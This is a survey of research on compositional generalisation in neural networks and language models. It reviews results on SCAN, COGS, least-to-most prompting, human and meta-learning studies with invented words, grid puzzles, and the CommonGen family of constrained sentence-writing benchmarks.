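| Substitutivity, common synonym | Give the same output when a synonym replaces a word | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, rare contexts | The same, when one of the two words occurred only in very short inputs | 60% | 58% | 90% |
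| Localism | Give the same output for a whole as when forced to process its parts first | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | Apply the general rule to exceptions in the training data | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The substitutivity and localism scores measure whether two outputs agree, not whether either is correct. Overgeneralisation is unusual because the error is itself evidence of a learned rule. A child who says "goed", for example, has evidently learned a rule for the past tense.

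SCAN tests only the first two properties. The "jump", "turn left" and "around right" splits test systematicity, and the length split tests productivity, though it also contains many new combinations. SCAN has no synonymous words or planted exceptions, and its scoring doesn't compare the output for a whole command with the result of processing its parts separately. The "jump" split closely resembles the second substitutivity test, because in both the network has seen a word only in the simplest contexts and must use it like a more familiar one. The "jump" split is harder in one respect, because no other verb means JUMP.

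The large advantage of convolutional networks on SCAN did not recur in the tests by Hupkes and colleagues. On systematicity, convolutional networks scored well below the transformer, and their 3-point lead over the LSTM was not statistically significant. They came first on localism, so the ranking of the architectures depends on the property tested. Hupkes and colleagues did not tune the networks for this task, and they warn against treating the scores as general claims about the three architectures.

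### More verbs and more kinds of phrase

With "jump" held out of SCAN, a network sees only three other verbs of its kind used freely, which is little evidence for a general category of verbs. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, propose that this lack of evidence makes such tests hard. They define type diversity as the number of different constructors of a type, or ways to build something of that type. For example, "a cat" and "the mice" use one constructor for noun phrases, and "a cat on a mat" uses another.

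The study began with COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Earlier researchers had found that transformers can handle a familiar noun in a new position but fail when a familiar structure moves to a new position. In training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects, but the test uses such phrases as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Transformers got about 2% of these sentences right.

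Moisio and colleagues added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but never the tested combination. Participial phrases ("a dog eating a bone") raised accuracy to 16.8%, adjectives to 26.0%, relative clauses to 55.4% and plurals to 69.3%. New verb tenses, which do not make noun phrases more diverse, raised it to 73.3%, a gain well within the variation between runs. Adding two invented noun-phrase structures as well raised it to 92.4%. Adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds left accuracy at 1.7%, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement.

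A competing explanation was that networks fail on COGS because of a surface detail, namely that the formula for a prepositional phrase never comes early in the training outputs. If so, participial phrases in subject position alone should help, since they put similar material early in the output. In a preliminary experiment, the score was 0.2% when participial phrases occurred only as subjects and 32.0% when they occurred as both subjects and objects. Apparently the network needs training examples in which different phrases fill the same roles before it treats them as one type. Surface details such as the order of terms in the formula did matter in some other tests.

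Moisio and colleagues built 120 variants of SCAN's training data, all but one about equal in size. For the "jump" test, they added up to 90 invented verbs that behave like "walk", as Patel and colleagues had done in 2022, while "jump" still appeared only alone. Accuracy was 3% with 10 added verbs and no other additions, and rose to 93% with 90 verbs. They did the same for a held-out phrase structure ("opposite") and for a held-out rule that reorders three phrases. In all three cases, accuracy rose from 0–3% to roughly 60–90%, so new structures were no harder than new words once the training data had equally diverse types of each.

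These results also conflict with a common way of grading splits, compound divergence, which measures how far the combinations of elements in the test differ from those in training. Earlier work on another dataset had found that accuracy falls as divergence rises. In these SCAN variants, each invented verb raised divergence by making the training data less like the fixed test, but accuracy rose too. High divergence can therefore reflect either a harder test or broader training data.

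Although the added verbs do not give away the answer, a network trained with them has not necessarily learned a rule. Lake and Baroni expected a learner with rules to extend them to a new verb at once, whereas the network needed dozens of other verbs first. Accuracy also usually levelled off below 100%. Moisio and colleagues say that their results do not imply human-level generalisation, however diverse the data.

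### Predicting errors from inside the network

Two recent projects look for the cause of errors in a network's hidden states. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, ask whether the state for a combined expression can be computed from the states for its parts. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves operations in this way. They train a small function $\star$ to make the prediction and measure how far off it is:

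$$HE = \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\; \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big)\right]$$

An and Du trained small transformers on a simplified SCAN and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 verbs, more than in training. Accuracy was about 40–60% whether the network had one layer or ten. It was lower, at 35–47%, when each training command had only one verb, so the training data included no examples of joining two. Allowing more than two verbs per training command improved accuracy only a little.

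They also inserted meaningless words into the training commands. As the number of these words rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose about sixfold. A curve fitted to the averages accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy, but that variation was only about five points. Training networks to keep the error low improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023), which is better evidence of a causal link between the error and accuracy.

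However, An and Du define the state for "jump twice" as the average of the states for its two words. In the version used for training, the function receives both word states, so it could succeed on this measure by learning to average them, whatever the network had learned about "twice".

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predict errors on individual commands. They start from the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap and can interfere. They average the hidden states for each word over its training contexts to get a direction $a_i$. For a command with $n$ distinct words, they compute

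$$CI = \max_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

This finds the word that overlaps most with the others. Commands with higher interference should fail more often.

They trained transformers on random samples of 4% to 80% of the commands. With 4%, accuracy ranged from 17% for the smallest network to 79% for the larger ones; with 80%, every size reached at least 96%. In nearly every network that made a reasonable number of errors, high-interference commands failed more often, but the correlations were modest, between −0.04 and −0.28. The pattern generally held among commands with the same number of distinct words, and interference usually predicted errors better than how often the words had occurred, alone or together.

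Lu and colleagues also compared 75 networks that differed only in their random starting points. A network's own interference scores predicted its errors slightly better than other networks' scores did, with an average rank of 42 out of 75, where chance would give 38. So the training data do not completely determine which commands fail, but chance differences in what a network learns seem to have only a small effect.

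Lu and colleagues did not test the "jump" split, and their account does not easily apply to it. They associate failure with words being represented close together, but in 2018 "jump" failed in a network that had *not* placed it near the other verbs. In the example Lu and colleagues show, the network trained on less data grouped words by function more strongly. Both findings can be true, because it may help a network to represent interchangeable words alike and to keep apart the words it has to combine. But SCAN often joins two verbs in one command, and these two requirements conflict when the words being combined are also interchangeable.

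### Architecture, coverage or the choice of split?

Neither architecture nor limited training data can fully explain the 2018 failure. Moisio and colleagues raised one transformer design's score on "jump" from 3% to 93% by changing only the training data, while the two-stream network usually scored above 90% with just three other verbs to learn from. Suitable architecture and varied training data seem to be partial substitutes, because a designer can build in the assumption that a word keeps its meaning in any context, or the data can contain enough verbs for a network to learn something close to it. Merely replacing recurrent networks with transformers does neither, which is consistent with ordinary two-layer transformers scoring zero on the original split.

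The choice of split explains why "jump" looked so much worse than "turn left", but it does not fully account for the failure, because the LSTM did almost as badly on "around right", which involves no new word. The claim that these networks lacked systematic rules also still holds, though in a weaker form than in 2018. Later networks got most of the held-out commands right, but the convolutional network's errors followed no rule.

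Producing outputs longer than those seen in training is a separate problem. The convolutional network scored near zero on the length split, and the two-stream network did no better than the GRUs of Bastings and colleagues, which scored about 18%. Moisio and colleagues kept output lengths nearly constant across their SCAN variants, so it remains open whether more diverse training would also help models produce longer outputs.

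## Rules and examples in the prompt: pretrained models and people on SCAN-type tasks

Networks trained on SCAN had to learn its rules from thousands of examples, and at test time they received only a command. A pretrained model can attempt the same commands without that training. Instead, the experimenter puts a few worked examples in the prompt, sometimes with a demonstration of how to break a long command into parts. To answer correctly, the model has to use what the prompt supplies and combine the parts of the command, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either.

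Using a prompt's examples is close to following instructions but not quite the same. The prompts in these experiments consist mostly of inputs paired with outputs and contain hardly any directives, so the model has to infer what to do from the pairs.

### Least-to-most prompting

The best-known result of this kind comes from Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their method, the model first breaks a command into simpler ones, then solves those in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. They used versions of GPT-3 and did not change the models' parameters.

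Take "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right", which needs 27 actions. In the first stage, the prompt contains eight examples of commands broken into parts, and the model divides the new command into "jump left", "jump around left", "jump around left thrice" and "walk opposite right". In the second stage, the prompt contains 14 short commands with explained answers, and the model solves one piece at a time:

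1. "Jump left" gives LTURN + JUMP.
2. "Jump around left" gives (LTURN + JUMP) × 4.
3. "Jump around left thrice" gives (LTURN + JUMP) × 4 × 3.
4. "Walk opposite right" gives RTURN × 2 + WALK.
5. The whole command gives (LTURN + JUMP) × 4 × 3 + RTURN × 2 + WALK.

A script then expands the last expression into the 27 actions.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with two simpler prompts. Standard prompting used the same 14 commands with answers but no explanations. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, used the same 14 commands with the explanations but without the first stage. On SCAN's length split, the accuracies were:

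| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 (100 commands only) | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

### How much had the prompt's author already composed?

Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover all of SCAN's rules, and the explanations come close to stating them. For example, the explanation for "look twice" describes repeating the output of "look" two times. But the chain-of-thought prompt contained these explanations too, so the jump from 16.2% to 99.7% must come from the decomposition stage.

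The grammar may explain why it mattered so much. Every test command in the length split needs at least 24 actions, which is possible only when "twice" or "thrice" follows a phrase with "around". Without that combination, the longest commands, such as "jump opposite left thrice and run opposite left thrice", need only 18. None of the 14 worked examples contains the combination, but one of the eight decomposition examples does, so the prompt's author had already broken down the one combination that every test command requires. That example breaks "look around right thrice" into "look right", "look around right" and "look around right thrice".

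The chain-of-thought errors fit this explanation. In four of the five failed answers the paper prints, the model applied "around" or "thrice" but not both. For example, it translated "run around left thrice" as three repetitions of LTURN RUN instead of 12.

The model still had to recognise the demonstrated pattern with other verbs and directions, apply one rule at each step and carry the results forward. The older code-davinci-001 scored only 60.7% with the same prompt. No worked example has an output of more than eight actions, so the final answers are at least three times as long as any in the prompt. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model writes short expressions such as "× 4 × 3" and a script does the counting. However, the notation does not explain the improvement, since all three methods used it. In a separate test, the model expanded such expressions itself with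 99.7% accuracy.

Only 13 of code-davinci-002's answers were wrong. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", once producing nine repetitions instead of twelve (four done thrice). In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", so it put the two correct pieces in the wrong order.

The 99.7% is good evidence that code-davinci-002 could use rules and a procedure supplied to it, but only weak evidence that it could put rules together unaided. For that, the 16.2% is the better measure, because the prompt contained every rule but not the combination that the test required. (The model may also have met SCAN during pretraining, though if so, it evidently did not help much with the simpler prompts.)

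Zhou and colleagues report the same success rate on SCAN's other splits, but those scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. On the "jump" split, for example, the 14 examples include "jump left" and "jump right thrice", so the verb is no longer held out.

A network can be given the rules in its input and still not use them. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a system, MIRAGE, that trained on randomly generated grammars and then scored 99.59% on SCAN using a library of SCAN "schemas", or reusable patterns. The paper also reports results for an ordinary transformer trained on SCAN itself with the same library added to each input. The library lowered the transformer's scores on the splits that hold out particular words and improved them only slightly on the length split. One plausible reason is that the transformer could fit its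 training commands without consulting the library, whereas a system trained on many different grammars has to consult some source of rules.

### People and invented words

When Lake and Baroni published SCAN, they only suspected that people would find the "jump" commands easy. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni tested people on a similar language. They invented its words because English speakers already know what "twice" does to a verb.

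They recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The language had seven words, and the meaning of each command was a row of coloured circles. Four words named one colour each. The other three were functions, shown here with one assignment of words, since the assignment differed from person to person:

- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED.
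- "Blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side of it, much like "after" in SCAN, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED.

Participants studied 14 examples in stages and could look at them throughout the test. Each function had two examples, and four more examples combined functions. One colour word, "zup", appeared only alone in the examples but was in every test command, as "jump" is in SCAN.

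Participants got 84.3% of the commands with a single function exactly right and 76.0% of those that combined functions. They got 72.5% of the longest commands right, which had six words and needed six circles, although no example had more than five words or four circles. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports an overall accuracy of 80.7% for the same participants' answers. These figures exclude five people who failed attention checks, as well as answers from any stage whose examples the participant had not mastered. With nobody excluded, accuracy was 72.0%.

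So people could do the task, but with difficulty. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never exceeded 2.5%. The comparison is uneven because the participants had used language all their lives, while the networks were trained from scratch.

Many of the human errors followed a pattern. In 24.4% of them, the participant gave one circle for each word, as if the function words also named colours. In 23.3% of the errors on commands with "kiki", the participant joined the two sides without reversing them. Code-davinci-002 made much the same mistake when it treated "after" as "and".

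Lake and Baroni also asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven commands without any examples. Seventeen gave one circle per word, kept the circles in the order of the words and gave every command a different answer. People seem to bring these assumptions to a new language, which helps when the language fits them and hurts when it has a word like "kiki".

The human scores are fairly direct evidence of recombination. Nobody told the participants the rules, and because the words were assigned at random, they could not know in advance what "zup" or "fep" meant. The examples that combined functions did help them by showing that "kiki" applies last.

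### Training a network to learn from examples

The main purpose of the 2023 paper was to show that an ordinary transformer could match people at this task after the right kind of practice. Lake and Baroni call their method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. It works as follows:

1. A program generates a random grammar with four colour words and three functions.
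2. The program produces 14 study examples from this grammar, along with up to ten new commands.
3. The network receives the study examples and one new command together as its input, but never sees the grammar.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely, and the process repeats with another grammar, 100,000 grammars in all.

A word may mean RED under one grammar and act as a function under another, so the network can't rely on memorised meanings and has to infer them from the study examples. The network had only 1.4 million parameters, which stayed fixed at test time. It received the same 14 examples that people had studied, drawn from a grammar that Lake and Baroni had kept out of training.

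The most systematic of ten training runs answered all the test commands correctly when it gave its most likely answer, and the ten runs averaged 92.9% correct. The same transformer trained in the usual way on just the 14 examples answered none correctly.

Lake and Baroni also wanted the network to make mistakes like people's, so in a fifth of cases they trained it on answers that imitated human errors. When they sampled at random from the best run's answers, 82.4% were correct, close to the human 80.7%. This agreement is not very surprising, since they chose the proportion of wrong answers to fit the human data. A version trained only on correct answers did about as well on average (93.6%), so the network's accuracy did not come from imitating human errors.

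A high score on this test requires both inferring word meanings from the examples and combining them, so it is evidence of both abilities, at least for languages like those in training. When Lake and Baroni applied the method to SCAN, error rates were 0.22% or less on the "jump", "around right" and "opposite right" splits, but 100% on the length split. They conclude that the method works when a new problem resembles the practice problems, even if the particular commands are new.

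The SCAN version also changed what "held out" means. In most training episodes, the program shuffled the verbs and directions among themselves, and separately shuffled the actions. "Walk twice" could become "jump twice", with an answer such as RUN RUN. The network therefore practised using "jump" as a verb in longer commands, but not with its real meaning. It had to take that from a study example at test time. If the 2018 networks failed because they did not represent "jump" as a verb, this procedure removes that cause of failure before the test. The result shows that a transformer can take a word's meaning from one example and use it in familiar constructions, but not that it could discover from SCAN's original training data that "jump" belongs in those constructions.

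Critics dispute even the narrower success. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* notes that the network can answer without explicitly inferring any grammar rule. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examined a model that Lake and Baroni had released and described as perfectly systematic, and found failures by their own behavioural criteria. It also found that slight changes to the distribution of training problems could produce blatantly unsystematic models. The original claim of perfection rested on ten test commands, though with many different assignments of words and colours, so the errors found in a wider search are not surprising.

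### GPT-4 on the same commands

In the supplement to *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, the same task as their human participants. The prompt listed the 14 examples and asked for the outputs of the test commands. It did not explain the rules or show how to break a command into parts.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
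|---|---|
| All ten commands at once, everything sorted from shortest to longest output | 58% |
| One command per prompt, examples sorted in the same way | 39% |
| Sorted as in the first row, with five other practice languages added | 33% |
| All ten commands at once, in random order | 14% |

Even the best score is well below the 80.7% for people, but the conditions differed in ways that could favour either side. People learned in stages, with feedback, and the researchers excluded those who failed to master the examples. Without these exclusions, the human figure is 72.0%. However, sorting the test commands gave GPT-4 a hint about how long each answer should be.

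The effect of order is more informative than the gap with people. The 14 examples carry the same information in any order, so a model that had inferred the rules from them would not lose three-quarters of its accuracy when they were shuffled, though some of the loss may be due to the missing hint about length. Scores also varied between assignments of words and colours, with a standard deviation of 19 points in the random-order condition. At least part of GPT-4's difficulty was therefore in inferring the rules from the prompt, and the test cannot show how well it would have combined them if it had inferred them correctly. Lake and Baroni did not try a least-to-most prompt, which might have helped to separate these two problems, and they acknowledge that better prompting or later models could do better.

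### Unseen combinations in grid puzzles

*Compositional-ARC* tests newer models, including one trained to reason at length before answering, on a visual version of the task. Each puzzle is a 10-by-10 grid containing one or two coloured objects. An object's shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour can each signal a change. In one puzzle, the shape signals a clockwise rotation, the colour a shift to the right and the neighbour an extension to the left. The signals differ between puzzles, so a model has to work them out from the examples.

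In the main test, the model gets six examples with one signal and six with two, then has to predict what happens to an object with all three. In an easier version, it gets three examples of the three-way combination it has to apply. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

| Model | Same combination in the examples | Only its parts and pairs in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
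| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model, low effort) | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter model tuned for grid puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| Small network trained by meta-learning | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The second column alone is poor evidence about recombination for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, because both failed most puzzles even when they only had to repeat a combination they had just seen. The other two pretrained models solved many or nearly all of those puzzles but still scored below 1% when they had to build the combination. In more than 30% of its errors, o3-mini applied just one of the three changes, so it had apparently found only part of the answer. This is the clearest sign of a recombination failure among the prompted results, although the harder version also requires a model to work out which feature signals which change.

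The examples contained enough information. When the researchers briefly trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the study examples of the test puzzles, its score rose from 0.7% to 78.2%. The model could apparently learn the combination from these examples when training changed its parameters, but not when the examples were only in its prompt.

The small network, with 5.7 million parameters, was trained on tens of thousands of puzzles of this type, but not on the three-way combinations in the test. It averaged 86.7% over four splits. Its average fell to 21.0% without the two-signal examples, but by only about 11 points without the one-signal examples. Like code-davinci-002 on SCAN, it did well when the examples already combined some of the parts, but badly when it had to combine them all at once.

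The general-purpose models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers ran o3-mini at its low effort setting. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compares models with people on sentences instead of grids. It reports that models did consistently worse on passive sentences than on active ones. It also reports that models extended a syntactic pattern only where an analogy in meaning could guide them, while people could also generalise from syntax to syntax. The paper cites earlier evidence that models use a new word most productively when they represent it near words of similar meaning, which fits the 2018 failure on "jump".

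## CommonGen: writing a sentence from words not paired in training

In SCAN and the tests modelled on it, a few artificial rules determine the one correct answer to each question. *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) sets a task in ordinary English, in which the way words fit together depends on facts about everyday life. The model receives a concept set of three to five common nouns and verbs, such as {dog, frisbee, catch, throw}, and has to write a simple sentence that describes an everyday scene and uses every word, in any inflected form. "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it" is one of many good answers.

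Lin and colleagues argue that the task requires two abilities. One is reasoning about everyday relations between things. "A dog throws a frisbee" is grammatical, but dogs don't throw, so a sensible sentence usually needs a person who isn't in the concept set. The other is compositional generalisation, because the test sets contain word pairs that don't occur in the training sets. A bad sentence isn't enough to tell which ability the model lacked. A model that writes about a dog throwing a frisbee may not have learned that dogs can't throw, or it may have learned this and still fail to build a sentence with someone else in it.

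### The concept sets and the split

Words picked at random often have no everyday scene in common. Lin and colleagues give {apple, fold, rope} as an example. They therefore searched six collections of photo and video captions for groups of three to five words that occur in the same caption. Sampling these groups by frequency gave a lopsided collection, so they scored each concept set $x$ instead:

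$$\text{score}(x) = |S(x)| \cdot \frac{\text{number of different words in } S(x)}{\text{total number of words in } S(x)} \cdot \rho(x)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of captions that contain every word in $x$. The first factor favours combinations that occur in many captions, and the second favours those whose captions describe varied scenes. The third, $\rho(x)$, is the total number of concept sets divided by the number that contain the most widespread word in $x$, so it is smaller for sets with very common words.

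The captions also serve as the training sentences. Because pretrained models might already have seen them, Lin and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write new sentences for the development set, which researchers use while building a model, and for the test set. The writers also had to state which everyday facts they had relied on. Lin and colleagues disqualified 171 writers for poor work.

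The result is 35,141 concept sets, divided as follows:

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept sets | 32,651 | 993 | 1,497 |
| of three words | 25,020 | 493 | 0 |
| of four words | 4,240 | 250 | 747 |
| of five words | 3,391 | 250 | 750 |
| Sentences | 67,389 | 4,018 | 7,644 |
| Words absent from training | – | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Word pairs absent from training | – | 96.3% | 100% |

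Lin and colleagues illustrate the split with the test concept set {pear, basket, pick, put, tree}. "Pick" and "basket" never occur together in training, and "pear" does not occur at all. A person easily sees that pears grow on trees, that people pick them and that picked fruit can go into a basket, and might write "a girl picks some pears from a tree and puts them into her basket". A model could write a similar sentence by treating "pear" like "apple" and applying what it has learned about apples.

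This example does not quite fit the definition of compositional generalisation, which requires every element to be familiar. A network trained from scratch on CommonGen could not have learned what a pear is. A pretrained model could have, but its training text very likely also included pears in baskets, in which case the combination would not be new.

The guarantee about pairs also applies only to concept sets. A training caption can contain words outside its concept set, so two words that never share a set may still share a sentence. Three-quarters of the training sets have three words, whereas every test set has four or five, so a low score may reflect the number of words to join as well as the novelty of their combination. SCAN's length split similarly mixed new combinations with longer outputs.

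### Free word order

A concept set has no order, but its words have to be shown in some order, so Lin and colleagues shuffled them at random. They then checked whether that order had influenced the people who wrote the references. In 96.97% of the references, the words appear in a different order from the one shown. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other, averaged −0.031 on the test set.

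Both figures are about what we would expect if the writers ignored the order in which they saw the words. For sets of the sizes used in the test, a random rearrangement would differ from the original about 97.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues wanted the order to be free because the best order for a sentence depends on the scene. Because any order is allowed, a CommonGen score doesn't measure whether a model can keep to a given order, a requirement that Sakai and colleagues later added.

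### Mean coverage, SPICE and the 2020 results

Mean coverage, the average share of the given words that appear in the output, can be high even when a model often leaves out one word. In *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Chen and Wan (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 a similar instruction to use certain keywords. The model's mean coverage was 94.69%, but its full coverage, the share of outputs that contain all the words, was only 82.15%.

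SPICE, a measure that Lin and colleagues borrowed from image captioning, compares the content of an output with that of the human references. A parser breaks each sentence into objects and the relations between them, so "the dog catches a frisbee" becomes roughly *dog*, *frisbee* and *dog–catch–frisbee*. The score depends on how many of these the output shares with the references. An output in which the dog throws the frisbee would match this reference on the objects but not on the relation.

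A sensible sentence also loses points if it describes a scene that none of the references describe, so even people score far below 100. Lin and colleagues scored each human reference against the others for the same concept set and got a SPICE score of 52.43.

They fine-tuned the pretrained models on CommonGen's training data and trained the other networks from scratch. Some of the results were:

| Model | Pretrained | Mean coverage | SPICE |
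|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a copying mechanism | No | 49.06% | 12.85 |
| ConstLeven | No | 94.51% | 20.05 |
| T5-Base | Yes | 76.67% | 19.87 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 79.09% | 23.57 |
| BART | Yes | 97.35% | 28.00 |
| T5-Large | Yes | 95.29% | 28.86 |
| People | – | 99.33% | 52.43 |

ConstLeven repeatedly revises a draft under a constraint meant to keep the given words in it. It included almost as many of the words as T5-Large did, but its SPICE score was lower than that of GPT-2, which left out a fifth of the words. A model can evidently include the given words without combining them sensibly.

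SPICE alone might not establish this, since it scores sentences by their agreement with the references. But Lin and colleagues had five graduate students rank sentences from six models by plausibility, using 100 concept sets that all six had covered. ConstLeven's sentence came first 3.2% of the time and T5's 26.8%, so a large difference in quality remained when coverage was equal. After weighting by coverage, the students' ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.94 with the SPICE ranking, which for six models means that the rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models.

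Later systems did modestly better. The best entry on USC INK Lab's *CommonGen Leaderboard* scored 34.59 on SPICE in June 2022, and the lab has since stopped maintaining the leaderboard.

These early scores are weak evidence about instruction-following because the models learned from thousands of training examples to use the given words. GPT-2's input, for instance, was just the words followed by an equals sign, with no explicit instruction to use them. If it dropped a word, it had learned the task imperfectly.

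### Forcing the words into the sentence

A program can also require the words to appear by steering the choice of tokens towards outputs that contain them. It does this during decoding, the step that turns a model's predictions into text. When Lin and colleagues tried one such method on their fine-tuned models, T5-Large's mean coverage fell to 83.98% and its SPICE to 24.3. They concluded that the method hurt every model, although in their figures GPT-2 and T5-Base gained slightly in SPICE.

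Newer methods can guarantee that the output includes every required word. In *Grab a Coffee* (2026), two decoding rules achieved 100% coverage on 256 CommonGen inputs with a base model. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) describes a setup in which the model is not given the required words and only the decoding procedure enforces them. Coverage obtained this way is not evidence of compositional generalisation or instruction-following.

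When nothing forces the words in, a missing word can itself be a sign of failed composition. Martínez-Murillo, Moreda and Lloret (2025), in *Exploring the Influence of Relevant Knowledge for Natural Language Generation Interpretability*, gave T5-Large concept sets along with related facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They picked out 121 sets for which these facts had turned a bad sentence into a sensible one. Then they removed the most helpful facts, generated new sentences and judged each one by hand:

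| | Sensible | Not sensible |
|---|---|---|
| All words included | 8 | 25 |
| At least one word missing | 34 | 54 |

For {cat, clip, hold}, the model wrote "A cat holding a clipped cat", which includes all three words. For {look, watch, window}, the remaining facts about "watch" concerned wristwatches. The model wrote that a man is looking at a window, which is sensible but leaves out "watch". Martínez-Murillo and colleagues suggest that the model omitted words it could not fit in. If so, the omission was more a failure to compose than a disregard of the requirement to use every word.

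With all the facts available, 111 of the 121 sentences had been both sensible and complete. The fall to eight exaggerates how much the model depends on such facts in general, because the researchers chose the sets where the facts helped. But the table shows that a sentence can easily meet either requirement without the other.

### CommonGen-lite

*CommonGen-Lite*, from the Allen Institute for AI, adapts the task to models that follow instructions. It has 400 concept sets, and the model gets no training on the task. The prompt asks for a short, simple sentence that contains all the required words, marks each word as a noun or a verb, and gives two worked examples. A missing word now breaks an explicit instruction, so coverage measures instruction-following in a way it did not in 2020.

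The overall score is a product:

$$\text{overall} = \text{full coverage} \times \text{correct part of speech} \times \text{win or tie rate}$$

The second factor is the share of outputs in which every given word has the right part of speech. The third is the share of outputs that GPT-4-turbo judges better than, or tied with, a human sentence for the same words.

| Model | Overall | Full coverage | Part of speech | Win or tie | Average words |
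|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (upper bound) | 97.13 | 99.00 | 98.11 | 100.00 | 12.84 |
| People (lower bound) | 48.57 | 99.00 | 98.11 | 50.00 | 12.84 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 45.11 | 97.44 | 91.78 | 50.44 | 14.13 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 44.08 | 96.33 | 90.11 | 50.78 | 14.90 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38.06 | 92.11 | 83.00 | 49.78 | 12.76 |
| Yi-34b-chat | 23.73 | 80.11 | 75.11 | 39.44 | 13.45 |
| Pallas-0.5 | 22.22 | 86.67 | 79.56 | 32.22 | 14.83 |
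| vicuna-13b-v1.5 | 18.75 | 85.89 | 79.56 | 27.44 | 15.02 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 16.36 | 88.78 | 80.11 | 23.00 | 17.89 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 11.03 | 84.11 | 73.33 | 17.89 | 20.15 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.45 | 88.56 | 76.44 | 15.44 | 16.06 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 10.13 | 82.44 | 72.78 | 16.89 | 15.76 |
| Yi-6b-chat | 10.07 | 71.67 | 63.56 | 22.11 | 13.32 |

According to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of software projects, AI2 created the code repository for this leaderboard in January 2024 and last updated it that March. The models on the leaderboard are therefore several generations old.

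The upper bound for people apparently comes from counting every human sentence as a tie with itself, while the lower bound comes from assuming that people win half of their comparisons with one another. The lower bound is the fairer comparison for a model, and GPT-4's score of 45.11 is only a little below it.

Omitted words have a large effect on the product. A missing word can't have the right part of speech, so it lowers both of the first two factors, and the judge's prompt also favours sentences that use all the words. Without the first factor, GPT-4's score would be about 1.6 times Yi-34b-chat's, compared with 1.9 times on the leaderboard.

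The judge's verdicts, too, reflect more than composition. For {hat, knit, pile, rock, sit}, the human reference was "The woman sat on a pile of rocks and knitted a hat." GPT-4 described a woman knitting on a rock with a pile of yarn beside her, which is surely at least as common a scene, but it lost. So did the nine other models whose answers AI2 prints for that set. The judge is prompted to prefer the shorter of two sentences about the same scene, and GPT-4's was longer. Mixtral's sentences averaged 20 words, compared with 13 for people, and it won or tied only 18% of the time. The models were also prompted to write a short sentence, so some of these losses may be due to poor instruction-following.

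A sentence can also win without being counted as using every given word. For {demonstrate, machine, sew, use}, the later GPT-4 version wrote about a tailor demonstrating a sewing machine. Its sentence beat the human reference, but the scoring program marked it as incomplete, presumably because the program did not accept "sewing" in "sewing machine" as a form of the verb "sew".

### MULTICOM: the same task in four languages

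In *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?*, Martínez-Murillo, Lloret and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can write a sensible sentence from given words in English can also do so in other languages they know. Their benchmark, MULTICOM, has 969 three-word test items in each of English, Spanish, Dutch and Valencian. They started from Spanish material and used machine translation for the other languages.

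Each item comes with a sensible sentence and a nonsensical one that uses the same words, and a model's output should be more similar to the sensible one. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the English output of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 0.558 against the sensible sentences and 0.364 against the nonsensical ones, a gap of 0.19. The gap was 0.09 in Valencian, 0.04 in Dutch and 0.03 in Spanish. English had the largest gap on every measure except BERTScore, which Martínez-Murillo and colleagues suspect does not distinguish sense from nonsense very well.

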